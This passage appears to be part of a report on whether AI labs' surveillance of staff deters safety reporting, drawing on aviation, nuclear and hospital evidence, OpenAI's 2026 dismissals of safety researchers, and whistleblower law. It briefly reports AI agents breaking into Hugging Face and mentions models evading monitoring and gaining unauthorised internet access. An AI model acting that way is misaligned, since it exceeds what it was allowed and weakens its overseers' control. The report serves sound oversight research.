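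The duty and the immunity also reinforce each other. When a controller makes a mistake that affects an aircraft, the pilot has to report it, and the controller is protected only if he reports it too, so each has a reason to report in case the other does. This works much less well when only one person has a doubt. Reports required by law are also not voluntary in the sense used here.

The rise in reports after the reform is still good evidence that controllers had been holding reports back. Investigators kept using radar and voice recordings, so the rise did not depend on less monitoring. Reports also rose within a year, which suggests that controllers had been afraid to report, since lost motivation would probably have recovered more slowly.

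The increase lasted, and Christensen gives an average of 308 reports a month across Danish aviation up to March 2007. After a safety campaign in 2002, reports of private aircraft entering runways without permission rose from 23 that year to 52 in 2003, then fell to nine in 2006. The campaign may have made people more alert to these incidents at first and later reduced the number of incidents. Overall reporting remained high, so the fall is less likely to mean that people had stopped reporting.

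### Vetting and free speech at nuclear plants

Nuclear power is a harder test than aviation because some of its monitoring treats workers as possible saboteurs. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long required plants to check people's identity, employment, credit and criminal history, and assess them psychologically, before letting them into protected areas unescorted. Plants must repeat the criminal and credit checks at least every five years under the NRC's access rules (section 73.56 of its regulations).

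The NRC's fitness-for-duty rules (Part 26) add random drug and alcohol tests. The number of tests each year must equal at least half the number of people covered. Workers lose access for at least 14 days after a first confirmed positive result, and permanently if they refuse a test. The rules also require behavioural observation, in which workers learn to recognise signs that a colleague is impaired or might be a threat, and must report any concern.

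Section 50.7 of the NRC's regulations also forbids employers from dismissing or otherwise discriminating against workers for raising safety concerns with managers or the NRC. Employment contracts and settlements may not discourage workers from raising them. Employers may still discipline these workers for unrelated reasons, and the section does not protect a worker who deliberately causes a violation on his own initiative.

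In a 1996 policy statement, *Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry to Raise Safety Concerns Without Fear of Retaliation*, the NRC said it expects plants not only to obey this rule but also to encourage concerns, review them promptly, prioritize them by their importance for safety, and tell the people who raised them what happened. The statement is not binding in itself, but NRC inspectors ask workers whether they feel free to speak up. In March 2016, the agency wrote to the Tennessee Valley Authority because operators at its Watts Bar plant did not feel free to raise concerns.

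The two sets of rules can conflict. A manager who wants to get rid of a persistent critic could claim that her behaviour is worrying and refer her for an evaluation. Section 50.7 forbids this, but the critic would have to convince somebody that her complaints were the real reason. AI labs could face the same problem with insider-risk investigations, since a researcher who keeps asking about other teams' safeguards may look like someone gathering information to leak.

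Events at the Millstone plant in Connecticut led the NRC to take these issues more seriously. In the early 1990s an engineer there, George Galatis, realised that the plant was routinely moving all the hot fuel from one of its three reactors into a storage pool in a way the reactor's licence did not allow for. He pressed his employer, Northeast Utilities, for years before going to the NRC. *Time* magazine put his story on its cover in March 1996, and by the end of that month all three reactors were shut down.

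An NRC review group concluded that Millstone's managers had long been hostile to dissent, and criticised the NRC's own handling of workers' allegations. That October, the agency ordered the company to produce a plan for dealing with employees' concerns and to hire independent outsiders to oversee it. The company replaced senior managers, trained supervisors and had executives review serious disciplinary action in advance to make sure it wasn't retaliation. One reactor restarted in 1998 and another in 1999. The third never reopened.

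Background checks and drug tests can't explain much of what went wrong at Millstone, because better-run plants had them too. The main difference was how managers treated people who raised problems. Galatis stayed motivated to report and did so repeatedly, but we can't tell from his case how many of his colleagues kept quiet, or whether they did so from fear or because they no longer cared.

A plant's staff can also have the information they need and fail to use it. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Rust had been clogging the filters of the plant's radiation monitors for years, and staff had recorded the problem, but nobody traced it to its source in time.

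Workers at a typical American nuclear plant are vetted and drug-tested, and they file thousands of internal problem reports a year. These controls therefore don't necessarily stop people from reporting problems. But there are no comparable plants without them, so nobody can tell whether nuclear workers would report more if their employers trusted them more.

### Hospital surveys

Hospitals offer better data on how staff think their mistakes will be treated. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) runs a database of staff surveys, and its *Surveys on Patient Safety Culture (SOPS) Hospital Survey 2.0* (2024) covers 284,036 staff at 445 hospitals. Only 64% gave positive answers about the response to error, which covers whether leaders treat staff fairly after mistakes, concentrate on learning and support those involved. More than 80% said that staff work together effectively,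 according to *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores* from AONL, an organisation of nurse leaders. Among the results AONL highlights, only staffing levels scored lower than response to error, at 55%.

Not all of the remaining 36% thought their hospital was punitive, since the survey also allows neutral answers. Hospitals choose whether to contribute data, and those with poor results may prefer not to. They could submit newer data in June 2026, according to HASC's *June 1 to 19 Share Your SOPS Hospital Survey Results* (2026), but the 2024 figures are the latest available.

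Jonathan Burlison and colleagues (2020) used an earlier round of the survey, with 223,412 respondents at 967 hospitals, to examine which parts of a hospital's culture are associated with reporting. Staff said that colleagues reported incidents more often where the response to error was less punitive. But the strongest predictor of reporting was feedback about errors, which includes telling staff what changed as a result. This held both for mistakes caught before they reached the patient and for those that reached the patient without doing harm.

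The result fits the earlier finding that people's belief in their own influence matters more for speaking up than psychological safety does. It also fits what happened in Denmark, where Naviair introduced feedback along with immunity. But the same people rated both the culture and the reporting, so a nurse who liked her hospital may have given it high marks for everything. The reporting figures are also staff estimates of how often people report, not counts of actual reports. Even if the link is real, more reporting could lead to more feedback, because a unit that receives many reports has more to give feedback about.

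The survey also doesn't isolate the effect of monitoring. Hospitals log who opens a medicine cabinet or a patient's record, and some have tracked hand-washing electronically. But the response-to-error score measures what managers do after a mistake, so hospitals with identical logs could get very different scores.

### Boeing's reporting channel

Many Boeing employees didn't trust the company's reporting system, even though aviation has a strong regulator, powerful unions and decades of experience with safety reporting. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, Congress ordered an expert panel to examine the company's safety culture. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of documents, drew on over 250 interviews, and in February 2024 reported a "disconnect" between senior managers and the rest of the company.

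Boeing had a confidential reporting channel called Speak Up, but the people the panel interviewed doubted that the company's reporting systems would keep communication open and prevent retaliation. The panel was also concerned about the Boeing engineers who check designs on the FAA's behalf. A reorganisation had made it harder for managers to interfere with them, but managers could still use decisions about pay and layoffs to retaliate. An airline's gatekeeper system largely avoids this problem because managers usually don't learn which pilot was involved.

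Boeing later said that Speak Up, its internal reporting channel, received over 500% more reports in the first two months of 2024 than in the same period of 2023. A panel had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight on January 5, and the company had then urged staff to come forward. Employees may have trusted the channel more, noticed more problems or been more worried. The FAA also saw a sharp rise in whistleblower reports about Boeing that year. If Speak Up reports had risen mainly because employees trusted the channel more, fewer people should have felt the need to go to the regulator.

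### Differences from AI labs

These industries show that heavy monitoring doesn't always stop people from reporting safety problems. We don't know whether it reduces reporting, because nobody has compared similar airlines or plants with and without it. Pilots and nuclear workers also knew about the monitoring when they chose their careers, whereas many AI researchers took their jobs before their employers began to monitor them closely.

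Reporting is also easier when people agree on what counts as a hazard. Danish air traffic controllers received a list of reportable events, and they can tell whether two aircraft have come too close. Researchers at an AI lab may disagree about whether a model's odd behaviour in a test is a hazard. A lab could list the clear cases, such as a model getting internet access it shouldn't have, but the list would leave out many of the doubts the lab most needs to hear.

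Confidentiality is also harder to provide in AI labs. Any of hundreds of pilots could have written a particular report about a busy airport, but a report from a small AI team can reveal who wrote it even without a name. An outside body would need to see commercial secrets to understand many reports, and labs have more reason than airlines to keep their problems from competitors.

The largest difference from AI labs is that pilots and nuclear workers can turn to someone with power over their employer. A pilots' union can withdraw from an agreement if managers misuse flight data, and the NRC can make a company change how it treats dissent before it restarts a reactor. An AI lab could adopt most of IFALPA's terms on its own, including the gatekeeper and the protection for late reports. But if the lab abandoned those terms after a damaging leak, its researchers would usually have no union or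 specialised regulator to enforce them.

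## What is known from AI labs

No known study compares how many safety problems an AI lab's researchers reported before and after the lab changed how it monitors them, so the evidence from labs is indirect. The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026 show in some detail something that could make researchers afraid to report, but not how many are afraid. Open letters and leaks to journalists show that some staff still speak up, but nobody counted earlier ones in the same way, so we can't tell from them whether speaking up has become rarer. Whistleblowing cases from other industries are the weakest evidence on this question because they include only people who reported.

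### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of an incident in July, when its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had also asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

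Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He says that nobody told him which messages were at issue or put anything in writing, and that talking to METR was his job.

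Balesni gives a similar account in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He says OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says that board members and top executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

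Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's e-mail. By her account, the company had given her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove that access when she asked. The executive's messages were mixed in with her own, and she clicked on a sensitive one by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

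On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. In it they write that the dismissals and the way OpenAI communicated them have made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They argue that staff can't tell what the company permits if conduct that was normal a month earlier is now grounds for dismissal. They deny giving The Information, a news outlet, details of model designs that would be harder to monitor, and say its article damaged their own work. They had also heard rumours about a leaked board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

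OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for speaking up. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that the company said a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. OpenAI told NPR that each of the three researchers had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, which include keeping outside auditors in the company and setting clear rules for working with them. OpenAI said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

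Later reports described what OpenAI may have been looking for. OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert over the messaging app Signal, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that the company reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. Redwood, an AI safety group, had examined the Hugging Face incident with METR, so at least some contact with its staff was to be expected.

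Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, since many people use them for ordinary privacy, but they prevent an employer from checking what its staff sent. OpenAI had particular reason to worry about leaks at the time, because its staff found the hidden recorder in an executive meeting room around September 30. Nothing in these accounts links the three researchers to the recorder.

The two sides may disagree more about which rules applied than about what happened. OpenAI could sincerely believe that Korbak's messages to METR mishandled information, while Korbak sincerely believed that sending them was his job. The researchers write that OpenAI was developing internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way. If so, the policies may have been less clear than OpenAI claims, and it would have been easier to break one in good faith. OpenAI has published no specifics,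 and the researchers know only what the company told them, so outsiders can't determine whether the dismissals were justified.

In a letter dated October 29, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They set a deadline of November 13, but OpenAI does not appear to have published its answers.

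### Fear or lost motivation

If the dismissals reduce reporting at OpenAI, chilling is the most likely reason. The three describe colleagues who still want to raise concerns but don't know whether it is safe. In the earlier decision rule, the dismissals raise q, the perceived chance of punishment, but don't change m, the wish to prevent harm. The engineer in the first example reported her doubt when she put q at 0.1. With the other numbers unchanged, she would stay silent once she put it above 0.15, so a single well-publicised case could be enough to stop her reporting.

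The dismissals could frighten staff even if OpenAI acted properly, because staff have heard that it dismissed three safety researchers without saying publicly what they did. If OpenAI had good evidence of a serious leak, an engineer who knew the details could see that her own safety report was nothing like it. Without them, she has to guess whether reporting could get her dismissed too. OpenAI may have legal or privacy reasons for withholding the details, but doing so probably prolongs the fear.

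Wang's case could especially discourage reporting, because she says she reported her own mistake within minutes. Colleagues who believe her may conclude that reporting their own mistakes won't protect them. A just-culture policy would treat an accidental click as human error, and treat repeated, deliberate reading of someone's mail very differently. OpenAI says there was more than one violation but hasn't said what Wang's were.

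Some crowding out is possible too. Checking an employee's personal phone is a very clear sign of distrust, and the experiments on control suggest that people who feel distrusted may do less of their own accord. But crowding out would mean that OpenAI's researchers had come to care less about preventing harm, and nobody has reported this. The three used their letter to urge their former colleagues to keep holding the company to its mission.

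The letter is also limited evidence that employees were afraid. Its writers had left the company a week earlier, they had an interest in showing that the dismissals did harm, and they don't say how many colleagues had told them they were afraid. People might also be afraid of one kind of disclosure and not another. A researcher who no longer dares to message METR may still tell her manager that a test is badly contained, and might even do so more often because she no longer feels able to report outside the company. Testing this would require separate counts of named and anonymous internal reports from before and after October 2026.

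### Open letters

Well before the recent growth in monitoring, staff at AI labs complained that they could not speak openly. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. They argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight, and asked for a culture of open criticism and better protection for whistleblowers, as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports. They also asked for an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent body.

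All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. This is a small but fairly clear sign of a chilling effect, because they wanted to warn people enough to sign but thought it unsafe to be identified. They described a threat from contracts rather than surveillance. When one signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI, he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement and risked losing about $2 million in shares, or 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares and would release former employees from such agreements.

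Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in the same year resembles the 2026 cases. According to Aschenbrenner, as summarised in *OpenAI #8* by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI reprimanded him for sending the board his memo on security, then searched for a reason to dismiss him and cited a leak that contained nothing confidential. In both years, OpenAI said it had dismissed people over their handling of information, while those dismissed said it was for speaking up. Two such disputes are enough to make staff wonder, but they can't show how OpenAI treats the many concerns that never reach the press.

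In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which called for slower development of the most advanced AI so that safety work could catch up. Korbak and colleagues count 394 signatories from OpenAI. By then, labs had been hiring counterintelligence staff at a growing rate for more than a year, so the letter is good evidence that monitoring had not left AI researchers indifferent or too frightened to speak.

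The letter is weaker evidence about safety reports. Someone who signs with hundreds of colleagues is hard to single out, and some executives at the top AI companies were also calling for a slowdown, so signing may have carried little risk. Signatories also didn't have to disclose a hazard that only they had seen. An engineer who would sign a petition might still hesitate to write, alone, that her own team's test is dangerous. The letter also came before the October dismissals, so it doesn't show whether people would be as willing to sign now. Wang coined the term "pacing", which the letter popularized, but nobody has shown that OpenAI dismissed anyone for signing.

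### Leaks to journalists

Researchers who don't trust their employer may take their concerns outside it. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that campaigns for better protection of AI employees, collected sixteen cases in which insiders anonymously told journalists about safety concerns between March 2025 and February 2026. Six cases involved OpenAI and five involved Elon Musk's xAI.

Some of these disclosures revealed things that outsiders could not easily have found out. In April 2025, insiders said that OpenAI had cut the time for safety evaluations of its main models from months to days, and had tested earlier versions of models instead of the ones it released. In September 2025, more than 30 current and former xAI workers reported that the company's chatbot, Grok, had produced sexual abuse material involving children when users asked for it. Other disclosures had less to do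 with safety, such as the complaint that Meta had submitted a specially tuned model for benchmark tests.

AIWI concludes that anonymous reporting is "now far outpacing public disclosure". It compares the sixteen anonymous cases with six in which whistleblowers gave their names, some of which unfolded over most of a decade. But it didn't count anonymous leaks from earlier years in the same way, so there is no earlier figure to compare with the sixteen. Leaks could have become more common because staff no longer trust internal channels, because the companies employ more people, or because more journalists now cover AI. AIWI also chose its 22 cases from more than 70 that it reviewed, so the numbers depend partly on what it thought worth including.

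AIWI reports that in every anonymous case, internal channels were missing, inadequate or part of the problem. That would be an important finding, but AIWI relied on public sources and didn't ask the companies about it. Journalists may also not know whether a source first tried to report a concern internally.

One of the sixteen cases is about monitoring. In February 2026, insiders reported that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT that could read employees' internal messages, emails and documents. The team used it to compare news stories based on leaks with these records and find which employees had access to the leaked information. If the report is accurate, this is some of the most direct evidence that a lab monitors its staff in a way that could discourage disclosures to journalists. The monitoring could also discourage internal reports if staff think the same tool reads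 those.

Companies can also monitor people after they report a problem. AIWI's named cases include Lukasz Krupski, who raised safety concerns at the carmaker Tesla after helping to prevent an incident. AIWI says Tesla then put him under surveillance and disciplined him. He won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but has not found another job. One of the six named whistleblowers still works at the company where they raised their concerns. These are famous cases, and people whose managers listened and fixed the problem would be much less likely to appear among them.

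### A survey of lab staff

A survey could reach employees who stay silent and so don't appear in letters or leaks. AIWI and Coventry University have designed one for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Its questions cover what concerns people could raise, what stops them, which channels they have and how their employer evaluates reports. In June 2026 the survey was still recruiting participants, and its page gave no results.

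Respondents to AIWI's survey don't have to name their employer, and AIWI says it won't compare companies. That should make people more willing to answer, but it also means the published results are unlikely to show whether staff at more heavily monitored labs report less. People who volunteer may also be unusually worried about safety or angry with their employer. AIWI has to confirm that respondents work at a lab without learning who they are, so it relies partly on questions that only insiders should be able to answer.

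AIWI sensibly advises people to take the survey on a personal device and a private network. This precaution shows how monitoring interferes with research on it, because the most frightened employees are the least likely to take part. AIWI may also deter some of them by promising on the survey page not to collect metadata, then explaining that, to catch fake responses, it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey.

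### Whistleblowers in other fields

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) looked outside AI to learn more about what motivates people to report. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American charity. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. For each case, they spent 1.5 to 3 hours reading interviews, news reports and academic work, and recorded dozens of facts about the person, the wrongdoing and what happened afterwards.

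| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Had a moral motive, perhaps among others | at least 87% |
| Had a grudge | at least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Feared retaliation | 43–83% |
| Doubted that anyone would act | 40–83% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unfairly | 20–30% |
| Damaged their career | 43–57% |

The figures are ranges because Beri and Baker couldn't always tell whether something had happened in a case. They counted the unclear cases as "no" for the lower figure and as "yes" for the upper one.

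The high share of moral motives suggests that intrinsic motivation matters for reporting, so a lab that crowded it out could receive far fewer reports. But whistleblowers have a reason to present themselves as principled. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing different people's accounts and looking at what each person stood to gain. They also cite a study in which pharmaceutical whistleblowers gave integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives, even though they could expect a share of any money recovered.

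A more serious problem is that everyone in the sample reported. Beri and Baker acknowledge this, and say that cases in which people stay silent rarely become public. A sample like this could miss a fall in reporting, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 people discover wrongdoing, and 300 of them feel a strong moral duty to prevent harm. If 10% of those 300 report it, and 1% of the other 700 do, there are 37 reports, 81% of them from the morally motivated group. Now suppose heavy monitoring crowds out that motivation in 100 of the 300, who then report at the 1% rate. There are only 28 reports, 71% of them from people who are still morally motivated. A sample of 30 whistleblowers couldn't reliably distinguish 81% from 71%, even though reporting had fallen by about a quarter.

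The retaliation figures could be too high or too low. Retaliation makes a case more newsworthy, so it is probably overrepresented among famous cases. But people who expected the worst treatment may have kept quiet, which would leave them out of the sample. The figures are decent evidence that someone whose disclosure becomes famous can realistically fear retaliation, but not that most people who report a problem suffer for it.

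The sample differs from AI labs in other ways. Only about six of the 30 cases were mainly about safety violations, and the typical organisation had tens of thousands of employees. Beri and Baker suggest that whistleblowers in AI could face worse social consequences because the field is small and close-knit.

Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually went to someone outside it. AIWI also found this pattern of reporting inside first and outside later in its six named cases. So if concerns at AI labs are moving outside, monitoring is only one possible reason. Staff may have told their managers first and got nowhere, like the two OpenAI employees who warned about unmonitored tests. According to the House Democrats' letter, OpenAI left those warnings out of its reply to an earlier inquiry from Congress.

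### Reporting channels at the labs

Labs have internal channels for raising concerns but vary in how much they have published about them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index, found in July 2025 that OpenAI was the only one of seven companies to have published its full whistleblowing policy. OpenAI did so after the controversy over its non-disparagement agreements. Other companies may have published theirs since.

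OpenAI's reporting policy forbids retaliation and gives staff a hotline they can use anonymously. The company's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets any employee use this policy to report a suspected breach of the framework. Anthropic's October 2024 policy lets staff anonymously tell the Responsible Scaling Officer about possible breaches of its safety rules. Reports about that officer can go to the board. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns in public.

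On paper, each company offers anonymity and forbids retaliation. Anthropic's policy is more specific about what happens when a report concerns the person who normally receives reports. Both policies are better suited to reporting a broken rule than to raising a doubt. An engineer who thinks a test is poorly contained may not know whether it breaches the safety framework, and frameworks are often vague about such things. She would more naturally mention it to her manager or in a team chat. Neither is anonymous, and the company can search the chat later.

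We also can't tell from a written policy whether people use it or what happens when they do. OpenAI had a published policy, a hotline and an explicit ban on retaliation when it dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang. Even if the dismissals were proper, three safety specialists still concluded, despite these measures, that their colleagues were afraid.

### Legal protection

The most important American law for AI lab staff is California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who disclose serious dangers. The European Union extended its whistleblower rules to breaches of its AI Act in August 2026. Members of both parties in Congress introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but AIWI still described it as a proposal in 2026.

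| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower rules | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Employees and contractors |
| What they can disclose | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Violations of federal law, failures to respond to substantial and specific dangers, and security lapses that could let foreign entities acquire AI technology |
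| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with power over the employee or the problem | The employer or a public authority, and the public in limited circumstances | The employer, regulators or Congress |

California's SB 53 protects fewer people than its critics wanted. Winshell (2025) writes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who is eligible and weakened the safeguards. An infrastructure engineer who notices a badly contained test may not qualify for protection, because managing such risks isn't her job. Other California law protects employees more generally when they report what they reasonably believe is illegal, but a dangerous experiment may be legal.

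The law also sets a high threshold for the danger itself, defining a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Most early doubts and near misses fall well short of that. Because the law requires large companies to follow their published safety frameworks, employees can also report violations of those frameworks. Staff therefore have more protection at a lab with a precise framework than at one whose framework lists only what the lab "may consider" doing.

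If an employee can show that a protected disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. That would help an employee who argues that a leak investigation was a pretext. But SB 53 probably would not cover the conversations at the centre of the OpenAI case. Korbak, Balesni and Wang probably held jobs that the law covers, but METR and Redwood are not public authorities or part of OpenAI's management. The EU rules and the bill in Congress have a similar gap.

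The gap matters more now that labs are promising to let outside evaluators in. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), points out that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers days after signing an accord with the White House that committed companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. All three writers help AI whistleblowers, and they accept the researchers' account more readily than the evidence strictly allows. Still, an employee whose job requires her to talk to an evaluator needs to know what she may disclose, and no current law clearly protects her if her employer later decides that she disclosed too much.

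European whistleblower protection is broader, but researchers in San Francisco may find it hard to use because EU member states and their courts enforce it. The European Commission's AI Office has run an encrypted tool for anonymous reports since November 2025. People outside the EU could use it to send information, but doing so would not by itself lead a European court to order an American employer to reinstate them.

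The bill in Congress would fill part of the gap in American law. It would cover contractors, as well as reports of dangers that are not catastrophic. It would also protect people who report weak security, as several OpenAI employees did before the recent spying cases.

SB 53 could also produce some of the missing data. Large developers must run an anonymous internal process for these disclosures, give each person who makes one monthly updates, and share the disclosures and the company's response with senior officers and directors at least once a quarter. The monthly updates are promising, since feedback was the strongest predictor of reporting in the hospital surveys. By the end of 2026, OpenAI's directors should have received three quarterly summaries from before the October dismissals and one from after them. A fall in disclosures in the fourth quarter wouldn't prove that people were afraid,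 because it could have other causes and the numbers may be tiny. But no outsider has data as good, and OpenAI could publish the totals without identifying anyone.

### Whether leak investigators can see safety reports

No lab is known to have published a rule that keeps its insider-risk investigators away from safety reports. The available evidence suggests that investigating insiders and handling safety reports overlap, at least at OpenAI. The company advertised for a security investigator who would work with the human resources and legal departments, which at most companies also handle employees' complaints. Korbak says that the head of safety, to whom a worried researcher might naturally turn, told him he had lost the company's trust. The head of safety may not have carried out the investigation, but colleagues may not see much difference.

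The leak-finding tool could also cast suspicion on researchers for reporting a problem through the proper channel. Suppose an engineer writes to her manager that a model's safety tests were too short, and three months later a newspaper reports the same thing. A search of internal messages for people who knew about the tests would find her e-mail first, while a colleague who had noticed the problem and said nothing would be harder to find. If researchers expect this, they have a reason to keep their doubts out of writing even when they trust their managers completely.

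A lab could reduce the problem by keeping safety reports in a system that its leak investigators can't search. If they needed access, perhaps because a report contained stolen material, someone outside the security team could decide whether to allow it, as airlines' gatekeepers decide who may learn a pilot's name. The lab could also rule that raising a concern internally is never grounds for suspicion. SB 53 requires an anonymous channel but has no express rule on which of a company's own investigators may examine it, so each lab currently decides.
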